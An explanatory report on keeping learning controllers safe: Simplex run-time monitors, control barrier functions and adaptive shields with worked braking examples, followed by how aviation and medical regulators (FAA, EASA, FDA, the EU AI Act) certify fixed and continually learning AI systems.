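The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. In every control cycle, a monitor measures the state of the machine and selects which controller to use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version for reinforcement learning in which the monitor also examines the action that the complex controller proposes.

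The original purpose was to let factories and armed forces replace software while a system was running (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and let them vote, which makes upgrades awkward. If a minority of the computers get the new program, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If a majority get it and it has a bug, the whole system fails.

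In a demonstration of Simplex, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control program and inserted any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The monitor handles an update by a learning rule the same way it handles these rewrites.

### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the speed stays the same. The car needs

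20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore has to start braking before the gap falls below 50 metres, whatever the learned controller has become.

At a gap of 30 metres, the car hasn't hit anything, but a collision is already unavoidable. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the system can keep obeying the rules. The monitor has to keep the car in the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable, meaning that from any of them the fallback controller keeps the system within the set.

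Engineers have to prove that the fallback does this. For the car, let h be the gap minus the braking distance v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate. Once the brakes respond, the gap and the braking distance both shrink by v metres per second, so h stays constant. If h isn't negative when braking begins, the car stops in time.

They also have to prove that the switch comes early enough, because the monitor checks the gap only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake if the gap at any check is less than about 53.4 metres.

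*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can void it. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the fallback priority on the processor, so that a faulty new program can't use up the computing time the fallback needs.

This argument assumes nothing about the learned controller except the limit on acceleration. The proof would still hold if the controller's parameters drifted or an update made it useless. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This is a big advantage over a certificate that covers only one set of parameters.

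But the proof holds only if the car can brake at the assumed rate b. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-road value of b will start braking at 50 metres, which is 40 metres too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s even though the monitor's code has no fault.

### An aircraft that can't simply stop

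The F-16 fighter has a monitor of this kind for its human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and it takes control when that path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

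Simulating the recovery during operation avoids having to work out every recoverable state beforehand, which is often infeasible for a complicated machine. But the simulated recovery has to end in a safe state. A car can stop, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might end with the aircraft circling in clear air. Longer predictions are also more sensitive to errors in the model.

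Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do most of the calculation in advance instead. The monitor may switch to a fallback controller too late if engineers overestimate the set of recoverable states, and it takes over unnecessarily if they underestimate it. A single set for all conditions is usually a severe underestimate, so Jäger and colleagues certify separate sets for different conditions and for several fallback controllers. The monitor then combines the sets that currently apply. On a wheeled robot, this method protected a learned controller that imitated recorded driving. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period.

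### Control barrier functions

Simplex hands over control completely, which in a car means sudden full braking. A control barrier function lets the monitor correct the controller's action by only as much as necessary. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, like the car's spare distance. The monitor allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The inequality limits how fast the system may approach the edge, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. With α = 0.5 per second and 20 metres to spare, h may fall by at most 10 metres per second. At h = 0, it may not fall at all. Even if h always falls as fast as the rule allows, it follows h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

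For the car, leaving out the brake delay, h is the gap minus v²/10. If a is the acceleration, dh/dt = −v − va/5, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s with α = 0.5, this gives:

| Gap | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller proposes an action within the limit, the monitor passes it on. Otherwise the monitor substitutes the closest allowed action. With a larger α, the monitor intervenes later. For example, with α = 5, the car may hold its speed until the gap is 44 metres, and then has to brake hard.

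The car always has an allowed action, because full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h isn't negative. In more complicated systems, a suitable h is hard to find, and a computer has to search for the closest allowed action in every cycle. Jäger and colleagues warn that the search may find no solution within the machine's limits, or may finish too late.

They also criticise these filters for chattering, meaning rapid back-and-forth corrections that wear out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues instead associate chatter with Simplex and recommend barrier functions as the smooth alternative. Both methods can chatter, a barrier filter when small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region keep turning the constraint on and off, and a Simplex monitor when it returns control to the learning controller as soon as the state looks safe. One remedy for Simplex is to keep the fallback in charge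 until the system meets a separate release condition.

### Shields that measure their surroundings

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call such a monitor a shield. A shield can also protect a program during training, when the program tries many bad actions. A shield designed for the worst-case surroundings can be very restrictive, so the shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) loosens its restrictions as it gathers measurements.

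Their basic example is a train that must not pass a point e. Braking is always allowed. Accelerating at rate A until the next check, T seconds away, is allowed only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is the train's position, v its speed and B its braking rate. This is the calculation that gave 53.4 metres for the car, without the brake delay.

In the adaptive version, the real braking rate is unknown, so the formula uses a lower bound on it. If all we know about the car is that it brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more, it has to keep 90 metres away. Once measurements show that it brakes at 4 m/s² or more, 60 metres is enough. The formula stays the same when the bound changes, and engineers prove in advance that it is safe for every value of the bound, as long as the car's real braking rate is at least that high.

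Noisy measurements can produce a false bound. The engineer therefore limits the total probability of error to a safety budget, and each statistical estimate uses up part of it. When nothing is left, the shield keeps its current bounds. With a budget of ε, Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the surroundings fit the model. The program may learn when to use the budget, but it must choose which measurements to use before seeing them. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and get an overly optimistic bound.

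They tested the method in simulation with three training runs per setting. Neither the adaptive shield nor a fixed one allowed a single crash.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a fixed shield | Reward with an adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
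| Train on more regular tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The robot task shows most clearly why adapting matters. The robot has a lamp and must cross a river without knowing where the bridge is. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the shield assesses whether the other aircraft is following the collision avoidance rules, and permits gentler manoeuvres if it is.

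The absence of crashes is weak evidence by itself, because the simulated surroundings obeyed the models used in the proofs. In all but the first task, the budget was one in ten million per episode, and by the 3/n rule, confirming that by testing would take 30 million episodes without a crash. The case for safety therefore rests on the proofs, while the experiments show that the shield reduces performance only slightly. Of the 32 statements that needed proving, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

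If the braking rate is a constant in the model, the bound on it can only get tighter. A car that measured its brakes on a dry road would keep the 60-metre limit even after it started to rain. The engineer has to include the possibility of such changes in the model. In one of the train examples, the slope of the track varies, but only at a limited rate, so the shield gradually loosens an old bound as the train moves.

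### A small drone in the wind

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, designed a barrier filter for disturbances that change over time, such as wind. A neural network learns the difference between how a drone should move according to a simple model and how it really moves. Three processes run side by side:

- About twice a second, the system finishes training a new version of the network on recent flight data.
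- Ten times a second, it compares the network's predictions with what happened and calculates an error bound D. With a 90 per cent setting, D is roughly the size that nine in ten recent errors stay below, with the latest errors counting most. This technique is called conformal prediction.
- A hundred times a second, the filter picks the allowed action closest to the desired one. An action is allowed only if it satisfies the barrier condition for every disturbance within D of the prediction.

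If the wind changes and the predictions get worse, D grows and the drone keeps further away from obstacles until the network catches up. (A drone's acceleration affects its distance from an obstacle only after a delay, through its speed. The filter therefore uses a version of the barrier inequality that also limits how fast the drone may approach.)

The guarantee is weaker than the one for Feng and colleagues' shield. D covers the true disturbance at a given moment with, for example, 90 per cent probability. This doesn't guarantee a 90 per cent chance of completing a whole flight without a violation. The proof also requires known limits on how abruptly the disturbance and the path can change. In simulations with one obstacle, the version of D with this proof kept the drone an average of 1.1 to 2.6 metres from the obstacle, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 metres for a simpler approximation. The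 real flights used the approximation.

In a simulated disturbance that alternately pulled the drone towards one obstacle and pushed it away, the new method had no violations in ten trials. Three versions of an older adaptive method broke the distance rule 42 to 47 per cent of the time. Pan and colleagues then flew a 38-gram drone in a figure of eight through a wind of 7.6 m/s from three fans. It had to stay at least a metre from the centres of two obstacles. The results are averages over five flights:

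| Controller | Time spent too close | Average distance from obstacle surface |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious filter without a neural network | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Older adaptive method, two versions | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |

Neural Barriers let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the cautious filter did, but the drone broke the rule more often. The worst intrusion averaged about half a centimetre with 20 seconds of initial data and about 12 centimetres with 4 seconds. An engineer who must prevent any contact would have to add a margin of at least that size, which would use up some of the space gained.

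### Objections to run-time monitors

A monitor's reliability depends on its model and its sensors, as the wet road shows, and bad data can make it dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that incoming data are plausible and that its components are still responding, and it doesn't intervene if a part it relies on has failed. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without protection.

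Engineers can also assume the worst about the machine. A car that always allows for a wet road would be safe on wet and dry roads, but it would brake 40 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. Too many needless interventions can lead people to switch the monitor off. While engineers were developing Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, an order that Hobbs and colleagues consider critical to its acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Adaptive shields also reduce needless interventions, because they are strict only while the measurements require it.

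Anisimov and colleagues raise the objection most specific to learning, which is that a shield can hide forgetting. If the monitor blocks every dangerous action, the controller can get worse without causing accidents, and the decline becomes obvious only when the monitor fails. Training behind a shield might even contribute to the decline. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, when the shield replaced an unsafe action, the training data still listed the program's proposed action, followed by the safe result. A program could learn from such data that accelerating towards the end of the line is harmless.

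Certified parameter regions address this by restricting the controller itself. A simpler precaution is to record every intervention, as Auto GCAS does, and track how often the monitor intervenes and how large its corrections are. If a car's monitor used to brake once every 1,000 kilometres and now brakes once every 10, an engineer can stop the learning and restore an older version. The log may not show a decline in anything the monitor doesn't check. A car that learned to drive more and more slowly would need fewer interventions, so its record would seem to improve. Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

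## Why aviation regulators certify fixed models

An airliner can use a controller only if a regulator accepts the evidence for it, such as proofs, test records and monitors. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are still deciding what evidence to accept for neural networks. So far they have focused on networks whose parameters stay fixed in use, largely because of how they approve ordinary software.

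### From a requirement to a line of code

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. It covers planning, requirements, coding, testing and version control, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The standard requires more work where a fault could do more harm. Engineers give each function a design assurance level based on the effect a failure could have: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety).

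Nobody can test a program for billions of hours, so the standard relies heavily on showing why every part of the program is there. Suppose the crew must get a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers turn this requirement into a more detailed, low-level one, such as "set WARN to 1 if height < 500 and the wheels are not locked down", and a programmer turns that into code. Traceability means that a reviewer can start from a requirement and find the code that implements it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. A line that switched the warning off above a certain speed would stand out, because no requirement calls for it.

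If a test fails, engineers can repeat it, find the fault, and run the same test on the repaired program. They record exactly which version passed, and every aircraft gets that version. If the program changes, they work out which parts of the evidence they have to redo.

### What a frozen network keeps and loses

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates a trained network into a mathematical function and the software that computes it. The software is conventional, and a reviewer can trace it back to the function by checking that it reads the right weights and multiplies them correctly. But the reviewer can't trace the function back to the requirements. If one of the weights is 0.37, the reviewer won't find the reason it isn't 0.36 in the requirements, and the engineers who trained the network can't explain it either.

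*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives for a network that reads runway signs, with level C as the target. One objective is to identify derived requirements, which come from design choices and not from a higher-level requirement. This was practically infeasible for the network. There was also no relevant way to measure how well the tests covered its low-level requirements, and structural coverage had the weakness already described for neural networks.

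Without traceability, unintended behaviour is much harder to find. Slides by Darren Cofer (2023) of the avionics company Collins Aerospace give an example from a Boeing collision avoidance network. A verifier called Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But the slides also list a case where the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A code review would not have found this mistake, because no single line of code contains it.

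The table compares what engineers can still show for each kind of system.

| Conventional evidence | Frozen network | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the function as a whole | Available | Available |
| Reasons for each detail of the design | Available for the surrounding code, not for the weights | The same, but the weights also change |
| Tests that give the same result again | Available if hardware and software stay the same | Available only if engineers also restore the parameters |
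| One controlled version | Available | Lost at the first update |

The FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called Overarching Properties that doesn't depend on tracing every detail. An applicant argues for three properties: the requirements describe what people want (intent), the system meets them (correctness), and anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the framework to a system at the highest assurance level, but the paper is research, not an approval.

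### The argument over "non-deterministic"

Specialists disagree about whether a frozen network gives repeatable results. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a committee that writes aviation standards, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* also calls neural networks non-deterministic. But Aerospace America reported that a 2025 conference panel on certification, which included Cofer, listed "All AI is non-deterministic" as a myth. Kyle Ford, also of Collins, described a frozen model to another panel as "Same input, same output every time", according to Evans (2025) in *Certifying the Future*.

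The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI as consisting of "fixed and deterministic algorithms", but a few pages later it calls for testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI".

Ford is right about a frozen network that has its own processor and always does its arithmetic in the same order, though he would not be right about the same network on a busy shared server. Training is usually stochastic, and EASA's *Concept Paper* attributes the randomness to training when it mentions the "stochastic origin" of machine-learning applications.

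Whether a system is called deterministic affects how people test it, because repeating an input is useful only if the output can change. The word can also sound more reassuring than it should. A deterministic network that wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" for a particular approach will do so every time, and engineers may be unable to predict which approaches cause the error.

### Learned and learning AI

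In the FAA roadmap, the most important distinction is whether the designer keeps direct control of the algorithm. With learned AI, engineers establish safety during design, and the FAA accepts one fixed version. The company can record data in service and use them to train a better network, but that network is a new version and needs its own safety assurance. How often the company can issue updates therefore depends on how quickly it can produce the safety evidence. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes updating as replacing one static model with another.

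The FAA considers it impossible to approve every version of a learning AI individually. A controller that updates 100 times a second goes through 360,000 versions in an hour. The FAA concludes that assurance has to "address the learning itself". An applicant would have to show that the learning rule never produces an unsafe version, whatever data it receives in service. This would be necessary even if the learning rule were deterministic, because the designer doesn't know in advance what conditions the aircraft will meet.

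The FAA mentions two ways to assure learning systems: build the assurance into the operating environment, or make it part of the learning process. It doesn't work out either in detail. A run-time monitor seems to fit the first, and a certified region that the parameters can't leave seems to fit the second. The FAA adds that learning systems may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

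It also raises questions about monitors, which it proposes to study for learned AI. One is why engineers would keep a verified system as a backup rather than use it all the time, if it can guarantee safe performance. The car in the braking example can't rely on its backup all the time because full braking is safe but doesn't get anyone to their destination. The question is harder for an aircraft, because a backup that can fly a whole route safely might make the neural network unnecessary.

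Responsibility is another obstacle to certifying systems that keep learning. Aviation rules depend on designers being responsible for their designs, and the FAA refuses to call AI a copilot because that could make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose 500 aircraft leave the factory with identical learning controllers, and each then learns from its own flights. A year later there are 500 different controllers, none of which the designer has tested. If one aircraft crashed, an investigator would have to find out what that aircraft's controller had learned, and a correction that worked for it might not work for the others.

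In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA gave learning AI a lower priority and expected work on it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. The FAA calls the roadmap a living document, but the first version still seems to be current.

The FAA wants companies to start using AI where failures do the least harm. The assurance level a function needs can vary between aircraft. On a small drone, level D may be enough for a system whose failure could cause a loss of control, but on an airliner such a system would normally need a much higher level. Regulators are therefore most likely to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones.

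### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

For its first attempt to certify a neural network, Collins Aerospace chose a modest function, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. Conventional software can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact network instead. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, and the function is at level D. According to Evans's report of the panel, Ford said the aim was to test the route to certification, not to offer a new capability.

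Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom is Cofer, describe the evidence that Collins gave the FAA:

- the design of the network, its intended use, and its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions it has to handle;
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained network was accurate and reliable enough to meet its requirements.

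Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year, and they agreed on a method of compliance, a way to use this evidence to show that the network meets existing airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle new questions in a particular project. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment.

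The FAA agreed on how Collins could demonstrate compliance for one low-risk function, which is narrower than approving neural networks in general. It didn't relax the requirements, although the network was only part of a larger piece of software. This account comes partly from Collins, the applicant, but the issue paper has an official project number.

The adviser is unusually easy to test because the conventional calculation can supply the right answer for as many inputs as engineers want. If they compared the two on 30,000 randomly chosen flights and found no unacceptable difference, they could be 95 per cent confident that such differences occur on fewer than one flight in 10,000 of the same kind. There is no such program to check a network that looks for obstacles in camera images, so people have to label the images themselves, and those images may not include an obstacle that an aircraft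 later encounters.

This evidence would not support a version that keeps learning on board, because Collins's test results would no longer apply to the network on the aircraft after its first update. The company could, in principle, compare each update with the conventional calculation before adopting it, but it would still be testing one fixed version at a time.

### EASA's guidance

Unlike the FAA, which started with individual projects, EASA started with general guidance. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works with a person and can carry out some actions under human oversight. EASA describes the paper as a set of objectives, not definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval.

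The central idea is learning assurance, in which engineers justify the process that produced the network's weights because they can't justify each weight. They have to show that the training data are correct and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, and that the network performs well on data it didn't train on. Development is usually drawn as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA extends this to a W, in which one V covers the data and training and the other covers turning the trained network into software and hardware.

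Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained by offline supervised learning, that is, before deployment and on examples with known answers. This excludes learning in flight. For now, EASA also excludes networks from components at assurance levels A and B. Even if the network is frozen, a company that changes the hardware or software running it must analyse which evidence it has to renew. The experiments on rounding support this requirement, since the same parameters can give different outputs on another chip.

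Two later proposals extend the framework. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. *Christmas Challenge*, a summary of the draft rules on the blog 120magl, lists online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. A blog is weak evidence for the wording of a regulation, but excluding online learning is consistent with EASA's earlier position.

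The second, a proposed third issue of the concept paper, came out on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 among the additions. Level 3 means advanced automation, where the responsible person may be far away or not involved at all. The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation. EASA (2026) didn't mention it in September either, when it described the framework to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, but it did call for monitoring after deployment and control of model updates.

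The new material on reinforcement learning doesn't imply that EASA would accept learning in flight, because reinforcement learning is a way of training that engineers can do entirely in a simulator. A network might practise a million landings, earning rewards for smooth ones, and then go into service with its parameters frozen. Conversely, a supervised network can keep learning during flight, as the one on the small drone in the wind did. More automation doesn't imply learning in flight either, since a frozen network could fly an aircraft with nobody on board.

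Reinforcement learning makes assurance harder, even if the network is frozen after training. Engineers have no fixed set of examples to inspect, because the network's actions determine the data it trains on. They also have to justify the simulator and the rewards. If the simulator models gusts badly, the network may learn a landing technique that works only in simulation.

The term "online learning" adds to the confusion. Agogino and colleagues use it for any training that presents examples one after another, including training that ends before deployment. The FAA avoids the term because people might think it means learning while connected to the internet. A certification rule would be clearer if it referred directly to whether the parameters can change in service.

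### The joint standard

The two authorities need a common standard because manufacturers may otherwise have to prepare separate evidence for each. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised networks that don't adapt in use, at level C or below. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), say that allowing only offline learning limits risk by "preventing online learning". They also say that a deployed model is software, and so is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That makes sense for a fixed version, but a system that changes every second could be correct at take-off and incorrect an hour later.

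The standard is late. A first vote by SAE members produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, and a report on what the technique would require is due in June 2027.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard won't be ready in time for its own rules, while the FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and not enough on the resulting network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model itself, such as its expected error, how much its output changes with small changes in input, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions.

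The experiments with different seeds support the FAA on this point. Le and Cao's ten networks were trained with the same code and data and had nearly the same accuracy, so their development records would have looked almost identical, yet a verifier could prove far more about some of them than about others. But tests of the finished network can't replace the development records, because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. If nobody collected data in fog, for example, a reviewer could learn that from the training records but not from a test set that also lacked fog.

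For now, a company that wants to improve its network after certification has to train a new version and show that it is safe. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft company Joby Aviation sees room for a compromise in which companies periodically update a trained model without fully recertifying it. Evans reports that Durand thinks regulators and industry still have to define how this would work, though medical regulators already accept plans for some future changes.

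## Approving future changes in advance

If every new version of a model needs its own approval, a company that has repaired a weakness must wait for a review before releasing the repair. Medical device regulators can avoid this delay by approving, along with the original product, a set of future changes, the method for making them, and the tests that each new version must pass. The company can then release any version that passes the tests without further approval.

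### The parts of a change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer needs no new review for a change that follows an approved "predetermined change control plan", provided the device remains safe and effective.

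The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and illustrates them with hypothetical devices. One is an intensive-care monitor that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

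The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, states this change and its limits. The monitor must give significantly fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may be lower than the original device's, but only by a fixed margin. The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.

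The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data;
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger the retraining;
- which tests the new version must pass;
- how it will install the update, inform users and watch for problems afterwards.

Suppose the original monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version detects at least 93 per cent. If the new version also detects 95 per cent of the emergencies in the test, the manufacturer needs about 320 emergencies to show this with 95 per cent confidence.

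The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original keeps small losses from adding up over many updates, as they could with Composer's releases.

A version that fails must not go into use, and the manufacturer has to record the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, it could keep testing a bad version until it passed by chance. A bad version with a 5 per cent chance of passing each time has about an even chance of passing at least once in fourteen independent attempts.

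The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together. It also has to discuss how one change affects another. This can be difficult even for a short plan, because five changes that the manufacturer can make separately allow 32 combinations.

### What a plan covers

The FDA's examples show how narrow a plan is:

| Invented device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new review |
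|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within the margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better recommendations for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
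| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Detecting more misplaced tubes | Also detecting collapsed lungs |

In the monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned and notices that the model can now predict instability. The manufacturer can't advertise this improvement without a new review, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the plan includes the change, and the manufacturer needs a new review only because it couldn't carry out the agreed test.

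Real devices have such plans too. An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people take ultrasound images of the heart.

The manufacturer, not the FDA, decides whether a new version has passed. In later reviews of the device, the FDA doesn't intend to check again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. It relies on the manufacturer's quality system, records it can inspect, and penalties. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. This arrangement saves both sides a lot of work, but a poorly chosen test in the plan can let through one bad version after another. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new review.

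### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA first proposed change plans in an April 2019 discussion paper, which divided algorithms into two kinds. A "locked" algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give a different output after a change.

A "locked" algorithm must not change with use and must give the same output for the same input, but a system can meet the first condition without the second. A chatbot with frozen parameters doesn't change with use, but it can give different answers to the same question because of random sampling or rounding. It is therefore neither locked nor adaptive. This distinction mattered little in 2019, when a typical medical algorithm classified images, but it matters for devices that generate text. In August 2026,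 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on subjects including evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

In the 2024 guidance, the FDA treats the difference between locked and adaptive devices as a matter of degree. The range runs from devices that change once a year or less, which the agency calls "primarily 'locked'", to devices that adapt continuously to new data.

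The guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, also known as continuous learning. StarFish Medical, a company that develops medical devices, reports that the 2025 edition does too. However, the FDA promises only to consider plans with automatic updates, so each manufacturer has to persuade it that the updates are safe for its device. The agency notes the added complexity and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". It also advises them to discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them.

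A system can test its updates automatically before installing them. A hospital's monitor could retrain overnight on the day's data, run the new version on a protected set of test cases, and install it only if it passes. The parameters would then stay fixed until the next night, much like the checkpoints of Cursor's coding models. The hospital would keep needing new test cases, and people may have to work out the right answers.

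Updates can also differ from one hospital to another. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer adapts the software to particular sites and installs each version only where it applies. The adapted software can suit local patients better, but an engineer investigating a fault has to find out which version the hospital was using. The FDA therefore wants labels to include information about site-specific changes.

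Other countries may adopt similar plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on such plans for software to harmonise the rules.

### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act allows something similar for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants and those that form part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after a "substantial modification".

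Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

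The AI Act doesn't prohibit learning in use, but it is less specific than the FDA about what a plan for future changes must contain. It requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. It has no counterpart to the FDA's protocol, with its separate rules for data, retraining, tests and updates. For many high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, providers carry out the assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write a vague plan and approve it, and a regulator might notice only after something had gone wrong.

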